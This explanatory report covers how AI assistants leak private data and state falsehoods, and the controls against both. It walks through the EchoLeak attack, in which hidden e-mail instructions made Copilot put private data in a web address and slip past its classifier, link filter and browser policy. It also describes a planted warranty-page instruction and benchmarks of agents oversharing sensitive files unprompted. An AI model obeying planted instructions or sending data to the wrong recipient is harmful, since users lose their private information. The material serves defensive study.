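In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient's medical data can properly go to her doctor, but sending it to a bank's loan officer would be a breach because the recipient and purpose have changed. Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on this observation, called contextual integrity, which judges each flow of information by the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a flow by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on.

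When the shop's assistant e-mails an order history, the body of the e-mail shows the type of information and perhaps whose it is. The recipient is in the tool call. The terms for sharing it, such as the customer's request, may be in the conversation or may not be recorded anywhere.

### What redaction finds and misses

Many companies start with redaction, the removal or masking of private details in a text. This works best for details with a fixed form. Most payment card numbers, for example, have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Only one in ten random numbers has a correct check digit, so testing it avoids most false alarms from parcel-tracking numbers of the same length. Access keys, the passwords that programs use with each other, are also fairly easy to find, because many have a known prefix followed by a long string of random characters.

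Names and addresses have no fixed form, so redaction tools have to estimate which words are personal details. Confidential plans are even harder to detect. The sentence "We will close the Leeds warehouse in March and tell the staff after Christmas" contains no card number, key or personal name. A filter for "Leeds warehouse" would catch it, but would also mask ordinary delivery notices and miss "the northern site". The sentence also stops being confidential once the company announces the closure.

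Software can also redact text before the model reads it. It can replace a customer's address with a placeholder and restore the address when a tool needs it, so the model never has the address and can't leak it. But this doesn't work for details the model has to reason about. For example, the assistant needs a customer's order date to tell her whether she can still return the kettle.

Data can leave in three ways that call for different controls. An attacker can plant an instruction, as on the warranty page. An agent can misjudge what data to share or who should receive it, with no attacker involved. Or the company can give the assistant too much access. If a warehouse worker asks what the manager earns and the assistant can read the payroll, it may give a correct, polite answer while following every instruction it received.

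### Leaks with no attacker

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data by misjudgement. It used 936 office tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check among the files and includes it, although the update doesn't need it.

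For each task, the researchers listed the private details and the people who should not receive them. They had a language model play three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and kept a detail only if the model judged in all three roles that sharing it would be wrong. They also compared the forbidden disclosure with the text of a privacy law. The agents received neither the list nor the law, and no task asked them to reveal the private details.

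The table shows six of the 12 agents. The framework is the software that runs the model and its tools.

| Framework | Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
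| OpenClaw | Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The leak rates are high partly because of how Guo and colleagues chose the tasks. They reworded the instructions to make leaks more likely, such as by asking for a briefing that someone could read on its own. They then kept only the tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The rates describe these difficult cases, and an ordinary office would probably see fewer leaks. The differences between agents are more informative. All six completed nearly all of their tasks, so a company that tested only whether agents finished their work would have no reason to prefer the agent in the first row to the one in the last.

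If every run of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the same independent 32.5% chance of leaking data, about 86% of tasks would leak at least once in five runs. The actual figure was 46%, so the leaks must be concentrated in certain tasks. A company could find many of these by running its own common tasks a few times before launch.

The results also suggest that redaction would help least with the kinds of data that agents leak most. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, which pattern matching can catch. They leaked 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences, which have no fixed form.

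An older set of models did somewhat better on *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks that mix essential and sensitive information. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. The tasks differ, so this doesn't mean that the older models are better at protecting private data.

Models can get better at judging whether a disclosure suits its context. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that prompting a model to reason about this reduced leaks, and that training reduced them further without making the model less useful. However, an attacker can still try to influence the model's judgement.

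### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a worker's e-mails and files, send private data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send the worker an e-mail containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that e-mail when the worker later asked a question, the instructions made it put private data into a web address in its answer. The chat window then contacted the address without the worker clicking anything.

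Copilot had several protections, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past each of them.

| Protection | What it checked | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Incoming text, including e-mails | The e-mail read like an ordinary business request to a person |
| Link removal | Links in Copilot's answer | It recognised one way of writing a link and missed another |
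| Browser policy | Where the chat window could load content from | It allowed a Microsoft service that could fetch content from other addresses |

None of these protections had the information needed to determine whether the data should go to that recipient. The classifier checked for an attack, while the other two checked for outside links and addresses, regardless of what the data was or who had asked to send it.

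Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It states that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, that customers did not need to take any action, and that nobody had exploited it, but it does not describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and that Copilot now strips incoming messages of the kinds of links and images used in the attack. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

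The second change is more general, because a new way of writing a link could defeat the first. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would be impossible if Copilot never used e-mails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. However, their table of defenses marks this measure as failing against the final step of the attack. The argument seems more convincing than the table, since the model can't follow instructions in an e-mail it never receives. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information and tested none of the defenses.

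They also call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a product in real use. That is doubtful, at least if attacks demonstrated by researchers count, because Willison lists 14 earlier cases, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later Copilot flaw that could also disclose information, with the same severity score and again no known exploitation.

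### Limiting what the assistant can read and where it can send

According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. A company can close such routes in advance and limit the data an attack could reach. Neither measure requires software that recognises malicious text.

The shop can start by checking permissions when its assistant retrieves data. Its software can attach the logged-in customer's identity to every search, so that the database returns only her orders, whatever query the model generates. If the assistant instead uses one account that can read every order, only the model's behavior limits which orders a customer sees. The same permission check would keep the payroll from the warehouse worker. This check has to happen before the text enters the prompt, because the model may repeat anything in the prompt.

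Permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot read only what the worker was entitled to read, but they do limit the damage. If the warranty page takes over the assistant during one customer's conversation, and the assistant has permission to read only that customer's records, the attack can expose her order history but not the whole customer database.

The shop can also restrict where the assistant sends data. If the e-mail tool accepts only addresses from the shop's customer accounts, it blocks the outside address on the warranty page, but it doesn't prevent the mix-up between two customers with similar names, since both have accounts. A stricter tool would take an order number instead of an address, then look up the order and the customer's address in the same account, so the model could no longer pair one customer's history with another's address. A customer who wants her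 budgeting service to receive her history would have to register the service in her account first, which is less convenient than asking the assistant to send it.

Lists of allowed web addresses need care because an address can itself contain private data. EchoLeak also showed that a list gives little protection if a permitted service forwards requests to other addresses. For a travel assistant, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends allowing only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones the agent constructs.

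Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication explains why these limits work. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them stops the theft. It can be hard to tell whether an agent has all three. Willison describes a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that provided the full combination because it could read public messages from anyone, read private code, and publish changes.

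Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change something. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attack that makes the shop's assistant cancel orders. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

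The shop would have three main options:

| What the shop restricts | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Answer from the shop's own policies and order records, without opening the manufacturer's page |
| Private data | Research warranties on the web, without access to anyone's orders |
| Communication and changes | Read both, but send an e-mail only to a trusted recipient or after a person has approved it |

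The rule applies to a whole session, but Meta allows an agent to change its permissions partway through. For example, it could finish its web research and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

Human approval is probably the weakest of these protections because, as Meta acknowledges, people who see many warnings tend to click through them. The rule also does little about an agent's own misjudgement. Guo's agents leaked data with no attacker present, so keeping out untrusted text would not have prevented those leaks.

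Some agent products now include controls of this kind. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes OpenClaw's option to run tools in isolated containers, which limits the files and programs the tools can reach. Users have to switch it on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary". Another program, nono, has the operating system enforce a list of what an agent may access, so the model can't override those limits.

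### Following the data with labels

Restrictions on a whole session are crude, because a single untrusted web page affects everything the assistant may do afterwards. Information-flow control instead follows each piece of data through the program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, illustrate it with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. Every value has a label containing one mark, both or neither. When the program computes a new value from $x$ and $y$, the new label contains every mark from either:

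$$L(f(x,y))=L(x)\cup L(y).$$

The order record has the label {S} and the warranty page has {U}, so a message based on both has {U, S}. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels of its inputs against a rule, such as "send nothing marked S to an address outside the customer's account".

Unlike redaction, this labelling works regardless of wording. The software would still mark a summary of the plan to close the Leeds warehouse as secret, even if the summary never mentioned Leeds, because it computed the summary from a secret file.

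Language models make this harder because nobody can tell which parts of the input affected a particular sentence. If one model reads the web page, the order record and the customer's request together, everything it writes afterwards, including its decisions about which tools to use, has to carry both labels. Soon everything has the same labels, and they no longer help to separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

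### How CaMeL handles the shop's e-mail

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, introduces CaMeL, a system that protects private data by dividing the work between two models. The design builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. A privileged model plans the task without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to e-mail her the details of her order and a summary of the kettle's warranty. With CaMeL, the privileged model would write a short program along these lines:

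```
order = get_order(current_customer)
page = open_page(order.warranty_page)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the warranty", page)
send_email(order.customer_address, order.details + summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time.

1. It fetches the order and attaches tags to it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Here the source is the shop's database, and the permitted readers are the shop and this customer.
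2. It opens the warranty page and tags it as coming from the web, with no limit on who may read it.
3. It gives the page to the quarantined model, which also reads the hidden instruction to forward the customer's order history. This model can only return text, so it can't send anything. The interpreter stores the text as the summary, with the page's tags.
4. Before sending the e-mail, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the action. The e-mail contains both the order and the summary, so it may go only to someone who is allowed to read both. The address belongs to the customer, and the policy allows it.

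The attack fails because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the page, so the hidden instruction cannot add a second e-mail.

The tags matter more when the recipient's address comes from untrusted text. If the customer had asked the assistant to send her order details to the claims address on the warranty page, an attacker could have replaced that address with their own. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no tags, would have sent the e-mail. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this as a flaw that CaMeL fixes. In CaMeL, the address would carry the page's tags, so the policy could block the e-mail or ask the customer to confirm it.

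CaMeL can also prevent some leaks that have no attacker. If the program tried to send one customer's history to another customer's address, CaMeL would block it because the second customer is not a permitted reader. This works only if someone has recorded the right readers. In the recruitment example, the policy would keep the background check from the hiring manager only if the company had recorded that the manager may not read it. Willison worries about the work of writing and maintaining such policies, and about users who approve every request out of fatigue.

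### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the first results on AgentDojo showed nearly all attacks stopped, with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirmed the protection but often found a much larger loss in task performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. Garby and colleagues, who also propose a rival system, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking section.

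Some of the protection may come from agents that stop early. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL resisted the attack but failed to complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before ending with a message. These tests used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a model better at writing programs would probably finish more tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared five models without any policies. They split each AgentDojo assistant into a coordinator and several specialised agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model.

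| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before the tool returns that output. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

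In these tests, CaMeL had a clear downside for GPT-5.5 and no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks were fixed, and that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. A company that handles sensitive data may still accept the downside, because CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents pass work to each other. Suppose the shop's assistant sends its warranty summary to a separate mail agent with the request "send this to the customer". The mail agent's privileged model treats the whole message as its user's request, including any instruction hidden in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by passing instructions and data separately between agents. After this change, no attacks succeeded, but the share of professional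 tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking within a single agent. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes", then change it to "no" if a customer has fewer than ten orders. CaMeL marks the variable as private only if the program makes the change. If the customer has ten or more orders, the variable stays public even though it reveals that fact about her. An attacker couldn't write such a program directly, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text, but a poorly written plan might contain one by accident.

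These results all come from benchmarks, so they don't show how CaMeL would perform with real customers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes to prepare it for use in companies, including replacing its restricted version of Python with a language designed for security.

### Bad content for a permitted recipient

In the shop's CaMeL program, the hidden text can still change what the quarantined model writes. It could make the model describe a two-year warranty as lasting five years, or add an insult or a link to a fraudulent website. The policy would let the e-mail through because the customer is allowed to read both her order and the warranty page. A stricter policy could ban text from the web in e-mails, but then the assistant couldn't send the summary she asked for.

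Controls on private data also miss harms that involve no attacker. A user who asks for weapon instructions is allowed to receive the answer, and no private data leaves. If the assistant misreads the refund policy and tells a customer that she has 60 days, it violates no data control, because she may read the policy and the answer goes to her. Meta lists hallucinations and misinformation in an agent's answers among the problems its rule does not solve. CaMeL's tags record where the refund policy came from and who may read it, but not whether the assistant reported it correctly.

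## What catches false statements?

A security filter would find nothing to flag in the false statement "You have 60 days to return the kettle". Nobody attacked the assistant, refunds are a permitted subject, and the wording matches the shop's other messages. Filters for harmful answers don't check facts either. Waibl and colleagues had a model write 1,000 harmful answers for testing such filters, but did not verify claims in them, such as the lethal dose of a cough syrup, because they lacked the expertise. They add that a filter's task is to classify intent and type of content, "not to audit factual accuracy".

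### Truth and support

To detect the wrong refund period, a filter needs something to compare it with. A groundedness check compares the answer with the documents the model received with the question. It therefore tests whether those documents support the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true.

| | The documents support it | The documents don't support it |
|---|---|---|
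| True | "You have 30 days", from the current policy | "Vinegar removes limescale", when no document mentions cleaning |
| False | "You have 60 days", from an expired Christmas page that nobody removed | "You have 60 days", when the policy allows 30 |

The check passes both statements in the left column and flags both in the right. It works as designed each time, but if the shop wants to know what is true, the results for the vinegar and the expired page are wrong.

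Published hallucination rates also measure different things. Some count answers that the supplied documents don't support, and others count wrong answers that a model gives from memory, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the assistant answers, "You have 60 days to return the kettle, and we pay the postage." Half of this is right. Because an answer can be partly right, a groundedness check usually begins by splitting it into separate claims. It then tests each claim for entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a given text entails a given claim.

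Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, turns these estimates into one score for the whole answer. With $r_j$ for the sentences of the answer and $d$ for the documents, the score is

$$S=1-\min_j\,\max_d\,P(d\text{ entails }r_j).$$

For each sentence, the formula takes the highest support score that any document gives it, then takes the lowest of those scores across all sentences. The shop's calculation might look like this, with invented probabilities and with claims in place of sentences.

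| Claim | Refund policy | Order record | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has 60 days | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The shop pays the postage | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The lowest value in the last column is 0.02, so the answer scores 0.98 and the check flags it. Averaging would have given 0.46, which would make the answer look half acceptable.

The formula can flag a correct claim that depends on two documents. If the order record gives a delivery date of 15 May, the assistant may correctly tell the customer that she has until 14 June. Neither the policy nor the order record entails that deadline on its own, so a check that compares the claim with one document at a time would flag it. The shop could join the documents first, but the entailment model would then have to calculate the deadline.

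### Why similarity is a poor test

A check that needs less computation uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar content have similar embeddings, so the check flags an answer whose embedding is too far from those of the source documents.

Sinha combined embedding similarity with the entailment score and a word-by-word comparison, and set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that fixes the detection rate in advance. Suppose the shop has 599 known hallucinations and wants to catch 95% of new ones. It scores the 599 and uses the 30th-lowest score as its threshold. If new hallucinations resemble the old ones, the next one's score is equally likely to land in any of the 600 positions among the old scores. Thirty of those positions, or 5%, are below the threshold, so the check misses about 5% of new hallucinations and catches the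 rest.

With $n$ known hallucinations and a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)\alpha\rceil$. This calculation doesn't use correct answers, so the method gives no guarantee about false alarms. Sinha's results at a 95% target show how much this matters.

| Answers tested | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
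| HaluEval: answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth: answers from several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio: biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The guarantee held almost exactly in every row, but the check would be useless for the ChatGPT answers. It flagged every correct answer and missed about 5% of the false ones, so flagging answers at random would have worked slightly better. Some false answers must have scored closer to their sources than any correct answer did. When Sinha lowered the target to 80%, the check still flagged 90% of the correct answers.

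The synthetic hallucinations were easy to find because each answer belonged to a different question. Models more often get a detail wrong, such as writing "60 days" instead of "30 days" in an otherwise identical sentence. A vendor that tests its check on swapped answers could therefore report no false positives and still sell a product that blocks nearly everything. The WikiBio figure is less certain than the others because only about 19 of the 238 biographies are correct.

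Sinha concludes that similarity measures, including entailment, fail in general, but the evidence against entailment is weaker. A single entailment model flagged every correct ChatGPT answer, while a combination of two flagged 57% of the correct answers and 93% of the false ones. That is far better than guessing, though the shop still couldn't use it.

### A model as judge

A language model can also judge whether an answer matches the documents. On the ChatGPT answers, Sinha's judge wrongly flagged only 7% of correct answers. Sinha treats this as proof that reasoning can solve the task, but the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of correct answers at the same detection rate, so the judge does outperform them. Sinha mostly calls the judge GPT-4, although it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An appendix also gives its false-positive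 rate as 11% rather than 7%.

If 100 of the shop's next 1,000 answers were false, a judge with a 67% detection rate and a 7% false-alarm rate would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 63 of the 900 correct answers. In Sinha's test, judging 200 answers cost about two cents.

Examples can make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, introduces FaithJudge, which gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other answers. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists how often FaithJudge found that models strayed from documents they had been given. The rates run from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. These models are now old, but the figures show that supplying the right document does not stop a model from misreporting it.

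### Asking the same question again

Some methods need no documents. A model that has no reliable information about a question may give a different answer each time, so disagreement between its answers suggests they are unreliable. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares the meanings of the answers rather than their wording, because "30 days" and "about a month after delivery" may be the same answer.

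They sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Let $P(c\mid x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to question $x$ has meaning $c$. The semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x).$$

The probabilities can come from the model itself or, where a customer has no access to them, from the share of answers in each group. Suppose five of the shop's ten answers give a period of 30 days, three give 60 and two give 14. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

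$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.45 here.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, had a model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

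Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.790, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy calculated on the words alone scored 0.691. The researchers left out the passages that contained the answers, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore cover answers produced without a source text, whereas the shop's assistant is given the refund policy.

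The method detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the assistant reads the expired Christmas page, all ten answers will give 60 days and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and use a narrower word, confabulation, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method can also raise false alarms, as in one of their examples, where some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and it treated these as different meanings.

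Errors may also vary less in meaning once a model has made the first one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on those that began a run, and the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. An entropy threshold that catches the first unsupported claim may therefore miss many of the rest, because the model continues from its mistake as if it were true. The larger models generally made fewer unsupported claims overall; the paper's title refers to how quickly answers deteriorate from beginning to end.

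Generating ten answers for every question takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations, which avoids repeated sampling. Farquhar and colleagues tried a probe that directly predicted whether an answer was correct. Its AUC was 0.687, and it did worse on types of questions that weren't in its training data, much as Fomin's attack probes did on unfamiliar datasets.

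### How often 2026 models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests what current models do with questions they must answer from memory. It defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate describes what a model does when it doesn't get a question right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

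A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that most answers are false. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the test, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 22% of the model's answers must have been wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or only partly answered.

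Which of these a company should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind the benchmark, argues that tests should penalise wrong guesses but not abstentions, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. A customer who gets no answer from the shop will write again, while one who gets a wrong answer may have a legal claim. The shop can't use these rates to estimate how often either model would misreport a refund policy given in its input, because the benchmark supplies no documents.

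### When the source itself is false

A groundedness check treats its sources as correct. Suppose someone puts up a false warranty page that lists five years of cover for the kettle, when it has two. If the assistant repeats "five years", the answer matches the page and passes. Sampling ten answers would not help, because all ten would come from the same page. If the assistant ignored the page and correctly answered "two years", the check would flag that answer.

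An injection filter should let this page through as well because, like the invented facts that Geng and colleagues planted, it contains no instructions.

The false page differs from a good one in where it came from, so the shop could limit the check to documents it controls, such as its own copy of the manufacturer's warranty terms. Someone would have to keep that copy up to date, or it would cause the same errors as the expired Christmas page.

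### Package names that models invent

False statements can also expose users to attack. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they install by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding model for a program that prints return labels, and its answer includes a command to install a package that doesn't exist. Normally the command would produce an error message. But anyone with an e-mail address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If an attacker has registered the missing package's name, the same command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

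Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this could happen with models from 2023 and 2024. They gave 16 models about 40,000 programming questions, some from the website Stack Overflow and some written by a language model. They compared the package names in 576,000 code samples with the registries' lists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) recounts that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models invented 21.7%. The models invented 205,474 names in total.

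Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and checked each package name against the live registries. He counted a name as missing only if two methods failed to find it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. The share of missing names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, no longer lagged behind the commercial ones, at 4.8%. But the best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the leading models had hardly improved. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because a Python package can have different names for installation and for use in code, and Churilov had counted some correct names as invented.

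All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four different companies' models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) is more reassuring, finding that newer models invent fewer packages and mostly make one-off mistakes. The prompts may explain part of the difference. That study took its prompts from people's conversations with chatbots, while a language model wrote half of Churilov's, and those produced about twice as many invented packages as the questions from Stack Overflow.

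Attackers don't seem to have exploited this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect people. His list of shared names was accidentally public during this time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to reveal a modest one. It is more worrying that the models still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

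Looking up each package name in the registry catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it, which makes the model's false claim that the package exists true. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already exist on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of well-known ones. A useful check therefore has to examine the package itself as well as confirm that it exists.

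### What to do with a suspect answer

When a check flags the 60-day claim, the customer still needs an answer. Blocking the response is reasonable if the documents don't contain the answer, but here the refund policy does. Blocking also withholds correct answers when the check is wrong. The judge in the earlier example would block 130 of the shop's 1,000 answers, and 63 of those would be correct.

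The assistant can abstain by telling the customer that it can't confirm the refund period and passing her question to staff. Farquhar and colleagues found that when models declined questions with high semantic entropy, they were more accurate on the rest. Abstaining helps most when the shop has no relevant document and an employee may know the answer. It is a poor response to a question that the policy answers in one line, and staff would soon tire of handling such questions.

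The assistant can instead cite the policy beside its answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes medical systems that answer from a pre-approved set of sources, which shows doctors where each answer came from and makes it safer to refuse when evidence is absent. A citation helps only readers who open it, and a customer with a broken kettle probably won't, though a doctor choosing a drug probably will. Citing the policy doesn't seem to shift the risk from the shop to the customer either. In the Air Canada case, the airline had to pay even though the correct rule was on its own website.

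Correcting a flagged claim does more for the customer. The software can send the claim back to the model with the relevant passage, ask for a new answer and check it again. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are false and the judge has the same rates as before. It passes 870 of 1,000 answers, of which 33 are false. If the software retries the other 130 until each passes, and each attempt is independent, about 3.8% of the final answers will be false. More attempts can't lower that figure, because the remaining errors are ones the judge missed. The result will be worse if the model misreads the same clause every time.

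A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. *Names Can Hurt* combined a detector for invented packages with retries and a fallback to another model. This produced clean code for 76% of 300 prompts, some designed to provoke inventions. The fallback fixed only 16.5% of the cases that retries had not fixed. Both models came from the same family, and the paper suggests pairing models from different families instead.

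Developers can also intervene before the model has finished its answer. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model generates them, but a monitor that relied only on the registry would still accept a name that an attacker had registered. Retrieval, which supplies the model with information in advance, also seems to help. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named when no defense was used and 11.5% when retrieval was used. Three of the other methods tested led to more invented packages than using no defense.

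The shop's software can take a fixed fact, such as the refund period, from the current policy and insert it into a prepared sentence. The model only has to recognise that the customer is asking about returns and doesn't need to write the number itself.

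## What does defence in depth need?

Defence in depth means arranging several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. This requires both depth and breadth, and a company can easily have one without the other. Depth means having several controls against the same threat, such as a scanner that reads the warranty page and a monitor that checks what the assistant does next. Breadth means having at least one working control against every threat.

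Let $m_{c,t}$ be the miss rate of control $c$ on threat $t$, meaning the share of cases it fails to stop. If the controls fail independently, the share of cases that get past all of them is

$$R_t=\prod_c m_{c,t}.$$

Two controls that each miss 10% would together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A control that cannot detect the threat has a miss rate of 1, so adding it does not lower the combined miss rate. For example, if the shop switches off its sensitive-data filter for order histories, all four imaginary filters miss an order history sent to the wrong customer, and their combined miss rate is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

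Published designs can share a blind spot in the same way. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) assesses six guardrail designs, crediting each with the strongest check it supports. All six miss the same class of failure because none compares two runs of the same task. In one example, a scheduling agent offers one time if a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and another if it holds a confidential interview. The offered time can therefore reveal the interview. A company that installed all six designs would still have no protection against this.

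Adding a control for an uncovered threat often prevents more incidents than adding another for a threat that is already covered. Suppose the shop's two injection filters miss 10 successful attacks a year, while the shop e-mails 40 order histories to the wrong customer and has no control to prevent it. A third injection filter that caught half of the remaining attacks would prevent five incidents, while a control that stopped half of the misdirected e-mails would prevent 20. The third filter could still be the better choice if a successful injection did far more damage than a misdirected e-mail.

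### LlamaFirewall's three scanners

LlamaFirewall, the Meta toolkit in the earlier travel-agent example, has some depth and some breadth. It has three scanners (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025).

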